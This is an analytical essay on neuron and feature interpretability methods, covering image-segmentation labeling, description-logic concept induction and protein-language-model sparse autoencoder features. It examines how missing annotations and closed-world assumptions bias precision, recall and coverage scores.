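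La Rosa and Gilpin present this as a way out of the closed-world assumption, by which they mean that researchers can match a neuron only to concepts in the few annotated datasets. Reiter's closed-world assumption is different: whatever is not recorded is false. Their method removes the limit on vocabulary but keeps Reiter's assumption, because once CAT-Seg has assigned "river" to a pixel, the pixel counts as a negative for every other concept on that list.

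The first experiment tested whether explanations got worse without human labels. It used 150 concepts from ADE20K, the current name of the ADE dataset, and the same kind of network as Mu and Andreas. Each neuron's activations were split into five ranges, with a separate explanation for each, because a neuron may respond weakly to one thing and strongly to another.

| Activation range | Mean IoU, human labels | Mean IoU, CAT-Seg labels | Concepts shared by the explanations |
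|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

In the strongest activation range, almost half of the concepts differ between the two sets of labels, even though their scores are very close. The labels agree more at the weak end, but this is not very reassuring. La Rosa and Gilpin note that weak activations often match no concept well, and the search then returns much the same default formula for many neurons.

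Some of the disagreements are trivial. One neuron got "CD player" from the human labels and "video player" from CAT-Seg, probably for the same equipment. Other disagreements come from errors, as when CAT-Seg labeled vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin used WordNet and counts of how often concepts appear together to sort the mismatches. About 12 percent of the concepts seemed to differ from their counterparts only in level of detail, but 19 percent rarely or never appeared together with their counterparts.

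La Rosa and Gilpin also left every NOT term out of the agreement figures, because different exclusions can fit a neuron's activations equally well. When they added new concepts to the list, they saw only the exclusions in the explanations change, which is a good reason not to infer much from any particular NOT term.

In the strongest range, the IoU was 0.079 with CAT-Seg's labels and 0.070 with the human ones. Each score measures overlap with its own set of labels, so the higher score does not show that CAT-Seg's labels are more accurate. If CAT-Seg and the neuron both confuse tanks with arcade machines, that raises the CAT-Seg score.

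### What the labeling model gets wrong

Human annotators mostly err by leaving things out, whereas CAT-Seg has to label every pixel. If no label on its list fits, it assigns the closest wrong one, and La Rosa and Gilpin warn that these false labels can distort the explanations for those concepts. Their results for 50 neurons on Pascal VOC 2012, which has human labels for only 20 kinds of object, seem to be an example. Precision and recall are defined as before, with pixels as the inputs.

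| Range and labels | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest, human | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.077 |
| Weakest, CAT-Seg | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.189 |
| Strongest, human | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.077 |
| Strongest, CAT-Seg | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.051 |

In the strongest activation range, CAT-Seg's labels raise precision and lower recall. Extra labels would have this effect because they cover more of the active pixels but also many pixels where the neuron is inactive. CAT-Seg probably produced them by labeling walls, sky and floors as one of the 20 objects. For weak activations, which cover large areas, the same labels more than double IoU. The search can also pick different concepts when the labels change, so false labels may not account for the whole difference.

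Catch-all entries such as "background" and "other" can help, but how well they work depends on how the segmentation model was trained. Overlapping concepts also lead to missing labels. If "cat" and "animal" are on the same list, the model can give a cat only one of those labels. If it assigns "cat", the "animal" label is missing, though no human annotator omitted it. La Rosa and Gilpin recommend a separate list for each level of detail, so that a pixel can have both labels.

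A labeling model that makes mistakes can still be much better than sparse human labels. In the water example, suppose a model finds 540 of the 600 blue pixels and wrongly marks 20 of the other 400 as blue, leaving 440 pixels as "NOT blue". For the unit that is active on all the water, "water AND NOT blue" then scores 0.44, close to the correct 0.40 and far from the 0.90 that the sparse labels gave. However, the model's mistakes may still fall on the same pixels as the unit's own peculiarities, and a check of the model's average accuracy would not detect that.

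### Birds, raters and a missing shop window

La Rosa and Gilpin designed their method mainly for cases with no suitable human labels. They tested it on one such case by explaining 2,048 neurons of a network trained to identify bird species from photos. Their concepts included species, colors and parts, such as "blue bird's wing". They compared the results with two alternatives.

One experiment used ADE20K's images and human annotations to explain the bird network. For strong activations, this produced labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are higher than most in the study, but neither object is relevant to telling birds apart. Good annotations evidently don't help much when the images are unlike those the network was trained on.

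The other alternative followed a 2020 update of Network Dissection, which replaced human labels with a segmentation model that recognizes a fixed set of classes. For the bird network, this model mostly produced the label "bird". In the strongest range, 67 percent of active pixels were inside the labeled area, but only 3 percent of the labeled area was active, so precision alone would make this general label look excellent. Mean IoU was 0.029, compared with 0.077 for explanations based on CAT-Seg.

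Nobody compared CAT-Seg's bird masks with human masks, so 0.077 is overlap with labels of unknown quality. The bird dataset includes human annotations of species and of the colors and patterns of parts, but La Rosa and Gilpin used only the names of these concepts. The annotations don't outline the parts, but they could have provided a partial check by showing how often CAT-Seg finds a blue wing on a bird that annotators described as brown.

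One hundred people were recruited to rate the explanations, and three were excluded for finishing suspiciously fast. Participants saw images with the strongly active regions highlighted, and rated from 1 (none) to 5 (all) how many of an explanation's concepts appeared there, had the right level of detail, and were relevant to the network's task. For the places network, explanations from human labels and from CAT-Seg both averaged 3.53 on whether the concepts appeared. For the bird network, the fixed-class explanations scored higher than CAT-Seg's on this question, 3.83 to 3.32. Every photo shows a bird, so the concept "bird" is hard to mark down. CAT-Seg's explanations scored much higher on relevance, 4.30 to 2.59.

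These ratings, like others of strongly active inputs, are closer to precision than to recall. If CAT-Seg had missed half the blue wings in the dataset, the study would not have shown it.

The strongest practical argument for an open vocabulary is that researchers can add concepts the list lacks. Neuron 1 of the places network seemed to respond to shop windows, but the 150 concepts did not include them. Both the human labels and CAT-Seg led to "trade name" instead. La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, generated new masks and got a formula with a higher IoU. They argue that a poor suggestion would have done little harm, because the search drops concepts that don't improve the fit.

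The human annotators may have labeled the concept, however. Mu and Andreas, who used 1,105 concepts, had already listed "shop window" as the best single concept for unit 1 in the same layer of the same type of network, with an IoU of 0.045. If this is the same neuron, the concept was missing only because the later study used a shorter list. Before concluding that a dataset lacks a concept, it is worth checking whether the concept was removed from the list.

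### Testing a NOT by adding the concept

Even perfect labels would leave some doubt about what NOT means. A unit might be inactive on blue water because blue suppresses it, or because it detects green water and blue has no effect on it. Labels alone cannot distinguish these cases. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) does so by changing the input. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation while the rest of the input stays the same.

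For a neuron to respond to the absence of a concept, something has to activate it by default, and a detector for the concept has to feed into it with a negative weight. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a channel that responds to red and blue and a negative connection to one that responds to green.

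For a more realistic test, they used networks trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in the final layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small square patch into a random corner of each. Some patches showed a concept that the method of Mu and Andreas had identified as a NOT term for that neuron. Other patches were random or came from the images that activated the neuron least. The table shows the mean activation for two of the networks.

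| Inserted patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Random, only neurons with a NOT term | 2.53 | 0.15 |
| NOT concept, same neurons | 2.51 | 0.15 |

The last two rows are the fair comparison. Pasting in the excluded concept lowered activation no more than a random patch did, apart from a difference of less than 1 percent in VGG19. So on average, the NOT terms did not identify anything that suppresses the neurons. The patches from the least activating images lowered activation by 68 percent in VGG19. Hesse and colleagues had selected these patches for low activation, so some drop was expected, but its size shows that suppression is common in these networks. In several cases the suppressing patches came from closely related classes. For example, features of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed a neuron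 important for recognizing border collies.

Some NOT formulas could still be correct despite this result, because an average can hide a few exceptions. A formula such as "water AND NOT blue" could also be a good description of when a unit is active even if blue does not suppress it. In addition, a patch in the corner is a poor test of a claim about the color of the water itself. Mu and Andreas ran a closer test by recoloring the water in a picture of a swimming hole, and several networks changed their answer to "grotto". This fits the explanation, but they report only the networks' final answers, which the new color could have changed through other neurons. Recording the unit's activation before and after recoloring would test the claim more directly.

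Insertion is very useful when labels are missing because the researcher knows that the edited image contains the concept and can compare it with the original, without annotating the whole dataset. The edit can cause other problems, since the patch covers part of the image and makes it look unnatural, which is why Hesse and colleagues included the random patches.

They also showed how a correction can fail when developers look only at what a network detects. They trained networks to classify photos of skin lesions in which every benign example had a colorful patch beside the lesion. A common correction penalizes the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The corrected network averaged 77 percent accuracy on photos without patches. But when the researchers put patches on the malignant photos instead, it classified only 17 percent of them as malignant, because it still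 used the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer. Penalizing the network for that as well raised the figure to 43 percent.

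## Labeling neurons with an ontology under open-world logic

Mu and Andreas built their formulas from columns in which a missing label was already a 0. Description logics, which underlie the web ontology language OWL, make the open-world assumption, so they leave a missing fact unknown. Concept induction is an explanation method based on such a logic, but it still treats an unannotated object in a negative image the same as an absent one.

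### From activations to a label

Concept induction searches for a description that fits one group of examples and not another. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) uses it to label the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a network that sorts photos from ADE20K into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. An extended journal version, *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026), combines the same label results with later analyses.

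For each neuron, they ran 1,370 images through the network and noted the highest activation. They used images that reached at least 80 percent of this maximum as positive examples and images at or below 20 percent as negative examples, and they dropped the rest. They then gave the learning program the names of the objects annotators had marked in each image, along with a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.

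The hierarchy can fill in some missing labels. If it places skyscrapers under buildings, a photo marked only "skyscraper" also counts as containing a building. La Rosa and Gilpin needed separate lists of concepts to get this effect. However, Dalal and colleagues linked an object to the hierarchy only if its name matched a class name exactly, so they could still miss an object marked under a slightly different name.

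The program looks for an expression E, which in this study was always one class or two classes joined by "and". In the ideal case, E meets two conditions, where K is the knowledge base:

- K ⊨ E(p) for every positive image p
- K ⊭ E(n) for every negative image n

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", which is to say that the statement on its right is true in every situation compatible with K. Often no expression meets both conditions for every image, so the program ranks candidates by coverage. Coverage is the fraction of examples that are either positives for which K entails E or negatives for which it doesn't.

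### Why "not entailed" is weaker than "false"

For any image, K might entail that it contains a crosswalk, entail that it doesn't, or entail neither. The condition for negatives, K ⊭ E(n), excludes only the first case, so the negatives can include images that might contain a crosswalk. Limiting them to images that provably have no crosswalk would require the stronger condition K ⊨ ¬E(n), where ¬ means "not".

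Consider four invented images and the candidate label "crosswalk". The annotator overlooked the crosswalk in image C.

| Image | Actually shows | Recorded objects | Example type | What K entails about a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | crosswalk, road | crosswalk, road | positive | present |
| B | crosswalk, car | crosswalk, car | positive | present |
| C | crosswalk, road, car | road, car | negative | neither |
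| D | sofa, lamp | sofa, lamp | negative | neither |

The label meets both conditions, so its coverage is 4/4 = 1.00. But image C shows a crosswalk and barely activated the neuron, which is evidence against the label. With complete annotations, coverage would be 3/4 = 0.75. K contains no statement that C lacks a crosswalk, but the label's score is the same as if it did.

Image D is also undecided, although it visibly has no crosswalk. A hierarchy plus a list of recorded objects can never prove that an object is absent, because it is always compatible with a situation in which every image contains everything. If Dalal and colleagues had required K ⊨ ¬E(n), no negative image would have met the condition for any of their labels, so they had a practical reason to accept the weaker condition.

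Extra rules could settle some cases. The rule "living rooms contain no crosswalks" would make D a proven negative if K also recorded that D shows a living room. Dalal and colleagues had scene labels for their images but did not add them to the knowledge base. With such rules, a learner could put undecided images in a third group and leave them out of the score. "Crosswalk" would still score 1.00 here, but the score would be based on three images, and C would go on a list to check.

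Missing annotations can raise a label's coverage. Suppose a neuron has 20 positive and 180 negative examples, and crosswalks appear in 18 of the positives and 30 of the negatives. With complete annotations, coverage is (18 + 150)/200 = 0.84. If annotators miss half the crosswalks in each group, coverage rises to (9 + 165)/200 = 0.87. If they miss all of them, coverage reaches 180/200 = 0.90, although the label then matches no image.

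Coverage is accuracy on the selected examples, and errors about rare concepts barely affect it. The results of Dalal and colleagues fit this pattern. Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated, and all 50 labels for the others had coverage of at least 0.96. The label "paper towels and jar" for neuron 60 had coverage of 0.999, but none of 87 new images found by searching for those terms activated the neuron. Missing annotations may not be the main cause of this mismatch, since a search through two million classes can easily find one that fits a few positives by chance.

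### Learners that close the world

These studies use ECII, a learning program that Sarker and Hitzler (2019) designed for speed and described in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*. In a single run, an older program, DL-Learner, makes many calls to a reasoner, which works out what the knowledge base entails. On an earlier task of explaining a neural network, one run could take over two hours, and the task needed thousands of runs. ECII calls the reasoner only once to list the members of each class, then compares the lists.

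With this shortcut, ECII counts everything outside the list of cars as "not a car", including an object recorded only as a vehicle. Strict open-world logic would require K to entail that the object isn't a car. So ECII in effect makes the closed-world assumption for negated classes, even though Sarker and Hitzler define the learning task by entailment. None of the 50 neuron labels contains a "not", so this problem doesn't affect their wording.

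Heindorf, Blübaum and colleagues (2022) state the closed-world assumption openly in *EvoLearner*. Their program runs a reasoner once and then answers every query by comparing sets, which works because they keep the knowledge base fixed during learning. They also tried DL-FOIL, another description-logic learner, but it did not terminate and they excluded it from their comparison. DL-FOIL assumes that some expression covers all the positives and none of the negatives, and almost none of their test problems had such an expression of reasonable length.

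The closed-world assumption is much safer when software has measured everything. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) ran DL-Learner with a closed-world reasoner on small patches of plant photos. Their knowledge base contained properties of each patch, such as edge strength and texture, with the values sorted into intervals. As with Broden's color labels, software computed these properties for every patch, so they didn't depend on an annotator.

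They tested 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a family of properties on held-out patches, and 13,164 (27 percent) passed. A pair passed if patches that fit the description activated the neuron significantly more strongly than other patches did, with at least a medium effect size. The drawback is that the descriptions concern textures and edges, so a reader who wants to know whether a neuron responds to leaves or soil has to work that out separately.

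### Checking labels on fresh images

For the ADE20K network, Dalal and colleagues used coverage and also tested each label on images from Google. They searched Google Images for the label, ran 80 percent of the results through the network and kept the rest for a later test. They called a label confirmed if at least 80 percent of those images activated its neuron. This threshold is a minimum for recall, assuming the search results show the concept.

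Concept induction was compared with two other sources of labels, CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text to match neurons with common English words. GPT-4 received the names of objects in the positive images and in a sample of the negative images, and suggested what set the positive images apart.

| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different confirmed labels |
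|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 |

Concept induction does best on the number of different labels, which is the measure Dalal and colleagues emphasize. GPT-4 does best on the number of neurons labeled, mostly with broad labels such as "bathroom" and "living room" that it gave to several neurons. Which count matters more depends on whether the reader wants specific labels or as many labeled neurons as possible.

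The confirmation step does not test how a neuron responds to images for other labels. The neuron labeled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, was active on 96 percent of the images for its label and on 85 percent of the images for other labels. Of the 20 neurons with confirmed labels from concept induction, 13 were active on more than half of the images for other labels. On the held-out images, 19 of the 20 neurons responded significantly more strongly to images for their own label. The exception was the "building" neuron, which had passed the confirmation step with 89 percent.

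Neuron 1, labeled "cross walk", was more selective. It was active on 165 of 186 crosswalk images (89 percent) and on 29 percent of the images for other labels. The rates for GPT-4's label for the same neuron, "street scene", were 92 and 30 percent. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer the narrow label to the broad one.

These rates almost certainly count any activation above zero. The caption to the results gives a cut-off of 80 percent of the neuron's maximum activation, but in a later table only 0.5 percent of the other images exceed 60 percent of the maximum. A neuron that activates weakly on 29 percent of other images is less worrying than one that activates strongly on that many.

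### Are images for other labels verified negatives?

The 29 percent is a false-alarm rate only if the other images contain no crosswalks. The method description in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) says that none of them contain the target label, but it does not mention anyone checking. These images lack a crosswalk label only because they came from searches for other terms, so they may still show crosswalks.

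Some of those searches were likely to return crosswalks. The examples of false alarms for neuron 1 include images found with "central reservation", "road and car" and "fire hydrant". Dalal and colleagues suggest that other road elements activated the neuron. That is plausible, but a crosswalk in the background would also explain the activation. For the label "road", the comparison images apparently include the results for "road and car", which should show roads. These images are unlabeled, and some are probably positives.

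If a tenth of the comparison images show a crosswalk, and neuron 1 is active on 89 percent of those, as it was on the crosswalk images, they would account for about 9 of the 29 percentage points. The other 20 points would come from the nine tenths without crosswalks, making the true false-alarm rate 20/0.9 ≈ 22 percent. The rate drops to 14 percent if a fifth of the images show crosswalks, and to about zero if a third do. We cannot tell from the search results alone which of these shares is closest to the real one.

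The crosswalk images are not all verified positives either. Among those that did not activate neuron 1, one showed mostly sky and a sign, and most of the others were computer-generated. The neuron may therefore respond to real crosswalks more than 89 percent of the time.

### From false-alarm rates to error margins

For each label, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler calculated error margins from the share of other images that activated the neuron above zero and above 20, 40 and 60 percent of its maximum. They also combined neurons with related labels. Neuron 22 alone was active on 99 percent of skyscraper images and 55 percent of others. Requiring four neurons to be active together reduced false positives to 13 percent of other images, but also reduced the share of skyscraper images detected to 81 percent.

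To test the margins, they needed images with more reliable negatives. They considered ADE20K's own annotations too incomplete, so they paid crowd workers to label 1,050 random ADE20K images by selecting all that applied from a list of 33 labels. Five people worked on each batch of 30 images for $5 each, about $875 in total. An unselected label might still apply, but this is much stronger evidence that a concept is absent than the image having come from a search for something else.

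The table gives the percentage of images without the label that activated the neuron, or all four neurons for "skyscraper".

| Label | Images | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross walk | Google | 28.2 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| cross walk | ADE20K | 21.5 | 16.4 | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| central reservation | Google | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| central reservation | ADE20K | 44.9 | 34.3 | 14.9 | 3.8 |
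| buffet | Google | 32.7 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| buffet | ADE20K | 40.1 | 25.8 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| skyscraper | Google | 13.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| skyscraper | ADE20K | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The margins were supposed to be upper limits, so the ADE20K rates should have been no higher than the Google ones. This held for 28 of the 33 labels when any activation counted, but for only 15 when the activation had to exceed 60 percent of the maximum. The "cross walk" neuron exceeded its margin at all three higher cut-offs, and at 40 percent its ADE20K rate was more than six times its Google rate. Some of the other differences are tiny and could be due to chance. The network was also trained on ADE20K photos, which may activate its neurons more strongly than pictures from the web.

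Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler reached a more favorable conclusion. They compared the two sets of images with 132 significance tests, one for each pair of label and cut-off, and 72 were significant. They then tested those 72 pairs together and found that the ADE20K rates were lower overall. But the first tests also looked for a decrease, so using them to choose the pairs makes the second test much less informative. The 72 pairs even include some increases, such as "mountain and bushes", which rose from 10.4 to 16.6 percent at the 20 percent cut-off.

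A more basic problem is how they interpret the margins. They write that if the "buffet" neuron exceeds 20 percent of its maximum, the network has detected a buffet and is wrong in at most about 12.4 percent of cases. But 12.4 percent is the share of images without a buffet that activate the neuron. The share of detections that are wrong is 1 minus precision, which also depends on how common buffets are.

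Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a buffet and the neuron detects all ten. It also activates on 12.4 percent of the other 990, or about 123 images, so 92 percent of its 133 detections are wrong. If half the images showed buffets, only about 11 percent of its detections would be wrong. A user who relied on the 12.4 percent figure for a rare object would trust the neuron far too much, even if every negative label were correct.

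Because the crowd-labeled images are a random sample of ADE20K, one could estimate a label's precision directly by taking the images that activate the neuron and calculating the fraction that workers marked with that label. The estimate would apply to photos with a similar mix of scenes, and for rare labels it would be based on very few images.

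## Protein-model features that fire where the database has no label

Dalal and colleagues had to pay crowd workers to check whether their negative images really lacked a concept. Checking is cheaper for proteins because several databases describe the same molecules, and one may have a label that another lacks. Researchers can sometimes use these differences to tell whether a unit's apparent false positives are real errors or the result of missing labels.

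A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model is trained on millions of these strings to predict hidden letters from the rest. This training uses no labels for what proteins do, but the model's activations still carry a lot of information about structure and function. In Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of the UniProt protein database, human curators mark where a protein has binding sites, domains (long stretches with their own structure or function) and motifs (short recurring patterns). UniProt has gaps even for the best-studied organisms. *Decoding functional proteome information in model organisms using protein language models* reports 1,012 yeast proteins and 9,158 proteins of the roundworm *C. elegans* that lack at least one standard kind of functional annotation.

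### Matching features to Swiss-Prot

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of the protein model ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters. Each of its six layers produces 320 numbers per amino acid, which the autoencoders re-expressed as 10,240 features. To find out what the features represent, they used the annotations of 50,000 random Swiss-Prot proteins to label each amino acid for each concept. They dropped concepts with too few examples, which left 433. For each feature-concept pair, they tried five activation cut-offs and kept the one with the highest F1. They counted a feature as matching a concept if F1 was above 0.5 on one half of the proteins and again on the other half.

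In the preprint, up to 2,548 features per layer passed the test. *From conservation scores to language models*, a 2026 review by Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, gives 2,309, apparently the figure in the version later published in *Nature Methods*. At most 46 individual neurons per layer passed the same test. The features covered 143 concepts and the neurons 15. Simon and Zou also trained autoencoders on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, and none of those features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches depend on something the model learned.

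Across the protein model's layers, fewer than 20 percent of features match a Swiss-Prot label. Some of the rest may have no clear meaning, and others may represent things Swiss-Prot's curators don't record. Feature 8386, for example, seems to detect a structural pattern called a hexapeptide beta helix, which has no Swiss-Prot annotations.

### Why recall counts domains

Simon and Zou changed the definition of recall because many features are much more specific than the annotations. Feature 7653 is active on two positions in the domain that defines tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. On the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set, its precision was perfect. But the domain is hundreds of amino acids long and the label covers all of it, so the feature's recall was only 0.011 and its F1 was 0.02.

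They therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active on at least one of its amino acids. Feature 7653 is active in every domain tested, so its recall rose to 1.0 and its F1 score also rose. They still calculated precision per amino acid.

This repair seems sensible, but it makes high recall easy to achieve on long domains. A feature that is active on a random 2 percent of amino acids would fire at least once in a domain of 180 amino acids 97 percent of the time. It would still fail the test because its precision is low. The test therefore depends mostly on precision, which missing labels lower.

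With perfect recall, F1 is above 0.5 whenever precision is above one third. A perfect feature's closed-world precision is the labeling frequency c, so the feature passes as long as curators have labeled more than a third of the concept's instances. A feature with a true precision of 0.6 needs c to be above 0.56 to stay in the list of matches. Repeating the test on the other half of the proteins reduces chance matches but doesn't fix this problem, because labels are missing from both halves.

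The same threshold also admits features whose label is too narrow. Three features matched the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, which bacteria use to take in nutrients, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Simon and Zou looked at the proteins that activated each feature most and found that only the highest-scoring feature was specific to these receptors. The other two also responded to similar barrels in other proteins. If their recall was perfect, their precision was about 0.66 and 0.44. Their unlabeled activations probably don't indicate missing annotations, because those other proteins aren't TonB-dependent receptors.

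### False alarms that were missing annotations

Simon and Zou found other cases in which the database seemed to be missing a label. Feature 939 is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. In the exception, B2GFH1, the sequence around the activated position closely resembled the labeled motifs. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for this protein in InterPro, which combines information from several protein databases.

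Feature 436 is active on a stretch of about 80 amino acids in peptidase S1 domains, which occur in enzymes that cut other proteins. It was also active on a protein that had no label for this domain in Swiss-Prot, but InterPro again listed the domain.

The remaining example is less certain. Feature 9046 (9047 in part of the figure) responds to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of the proteins that activated it had no labeled binding sites, only text suggesting what kind of enzyme they were. One had labeled sites right next to the activated positions. Simon and Zou used that protein to propose where the others might bind a sugar compound and magnesium, and they say these proposals need further validation.

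Simon and Zou note that even in the confirmed cases, InterPro shows only that the motif or domain is "somewhere in this protein", while the feature is active at particular positions. If the Nudix motif were elsewhere in B2GFH1, the activation would still be a false positive. That is unlikely because the sequence closely resembles the labeled motifs, but comparing the positions would confirm whether they match.

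In an open review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, the reviewers ask why B2GFH1 had no label, whether BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have suggested one, and whether TrEMBL, the automatically annotated part of UniProt, already had it. If so, the feature is less useful as an annotation tool, but the concept attribution was still scored against an incomplete label column. An easy improvement would be to run the similarity search on all the proteins before computing any scores.

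Missing labels may have lowered these features' precision only slightly. If feature 939 were active on one amino acid in each of 40 labeled proteins and on one in B2GFH1, the missing label would lower its precision from 1.00 to 40/41, or 0.98. Simon and Zou write that false positives "often indicate missing annotations", but they give only a few examples and don't report how many false positives they checked, so we can't tell how common such gaps are.

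### More databases, and a concept that software can measure

In a follow-up from the same group, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) searched for missing labels on a larger scale. They matched features against more than 20 annotation sources and compared the three-dimensional shapes of the regions where a feature was active. With this method they identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure and evolutionary relationship. Of their 10,240 features, 615 were active on consistently similar shapes in unannotated proteins from environmental samples, and these features linked at least 8,077 such proteins to known ones.

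Adding label sources leaves fewer labels missing, but it also gives each feature more labels to match by chance. Protein shape is useful as a second kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on whether a curator has annotated the protein.

CATH lacks many more labels than these 491. *CATHe* describes a classifier, also built on protein language models, that assigned CATH labels to 4.62 million domains already listed in the Pfam database. Structural comparison supported 90.86 percent of the predictions for a subset of human domains. That percentage is more informative than a list of successes because its denominator includes the unsupported predictions.

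Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, used concepts that software can measure for every amino acid. From predicted structures, they computed how the protein's backbone bends and twists around each position, along with a rough summary of the nearby amino acids. For each ESM-2 feature, they trained a classifier to predict from these measurements where the feature would be active. In layer 4, the classifiers did better than chance for 93 percent of features, compared with 61 percent for InterPro labels applied to individual amino acids. The geometry also separated features that shared an InterPro label but responded to different shapes.

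These percentages can't be compared with the "fewer than 20 percent" in *InterPLM*. Setlur and colleagues required only that a prediction beat shuffled activations, and they point out that passing this test is little indication of how strong the prediction is. As with Broden's color labels, every amino acid with a predicted structure is checked, although the structure could be wrong. But a biologist can't tell what a bend is for just from knowing that a feature responds to it.

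### Checking only where the feature is active

Simon and Zou followed up on unlabeled proteins only for features they already had reason to match to a concept, and only where those features were active. Both choices favor the features. Features that scored below the threshold because their concept had few labels were never rechecked for that concept. For the remaining features, a recheck could turn false alarms into correct detections but could not reveal misses.

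In an invented example, 200 of 25,000 proteins carry the label for some motif. A feature is active on 180 of them and on 60 unlabeled proteins. A researcher checks those 60 and finds the motif in 45. A colleague checks a random 1,000 of the 24,740 proteins that have no label and did not activate the feature, and finds the motif in eight. At that rate, about 198 of the 24,740 have the motif but neither the label nor an active feature. For simplicity, the table scores whole proteins.

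| | Labels as found | After checking the 60 | After also sampling inactive proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, has the motif | 180 | 225 | 225 |
| Active, lacks the motif | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Inactive, has the motif | 20 | 20 | about 218 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The one-sided check raises F1 from 0.82 to 0.93, but the full check lowers it to 0.66. The original score was therefore too high, although the one-sided check made it look too low. Shared misses like these are quite plausible for proteins, because curators know most about well-studied families and a model trained on known sequences probably also does best on families with many members.

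The example also shows that such scores aren't always lower bounds, though they are often described that way. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a chat model to predict protein structures and matched its SAE features to Swiss-Prot annotations. They labeled 13.7 percent of the features, compared with 1.1 percent for an untrained autoencoder. They state that a missing annotation counts as a negative, "so the label scores are lower bounds". This is true of precision, which can't fall when labels are added, but recall and F1 can fall, as the table shows.

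### What a fair audit would involve

For a motif such as the Nudix box, a fair audit would take little work. InterPro entries are available in bulk, so Simon and Zou could have looked up all 50,000 proteins instead of just the one that activated feature 939. That would show how many Nudix proteins Swiss-Prot leaves unlabeled, and how many of those the feature detects. InterPro is incomplete too, so a protein without an entry still wouldn't be a verified negative, but the lookup would at least apply the same check to active and inactive proteins.

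Where no second database exists, someone has to check a sample of proteins. The sample should include unlabeled proteins that don't activate the feature, and the check should cover features that narrowly failed to match a concept as well as those that matched. The checkers shouldn't know which proteins activated the feature, because people see a resemblance more easily when they expect one. They should also decide beforehand what counts as confirmation, including whether the motif has to be at the activated position.

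Estimating recall this way takes many checks when the concept is rare. In the example, finding eight motifs among 1,000 proteins is compatible with a recall anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.68. The auditors could narrow the range by checking more of the proteins that BLAST or another tool flags as likely positives, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Positive-unlabeled learning, which researchers have also applied to protein databases, does not require such checks.

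The best evidence for the glycosyltransferase binding sites would come from mutating a suggested site in the laboratory and measuring whether the enzyme still works, since this test doesn't rely on annotations. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* gives some reason to expect the test to be informative. It compared SAE features with experiments that measure the effects of many mutations, and found that mutations that silenced a concept feature at more positions caused a greater loss of function.

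### Unlabeled viruses in bacterial genomes

In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) did something close to such an audit on DNA. They tested how well DNA language models find prophages, which are virus genomes inserted into a bacterium's own genome. The test used 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. At least two of seventeen models flagged 305 further regions that overlapped no annotation. The team reviewed each one by hand, looking for genes that build the virus's head and tail and for other signs of a virus.

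| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely phage | 22 |
| Possible phage | 92 |
| Weak phage signal | 113 |
| Genomic island or similar mobile element | 47 |
| Unlikely phage | 31 |

Only 7 percent of the apparent false alarms were likely prophages, or 37 percent counting all the possible ones. This is a reason not to generalize from the Nudix example, where the one unlabeled protein turned out to have the motif. Even among the regions that at least ten models had flagged, the reviewers classified nine as likely phages and ten as weak signals.

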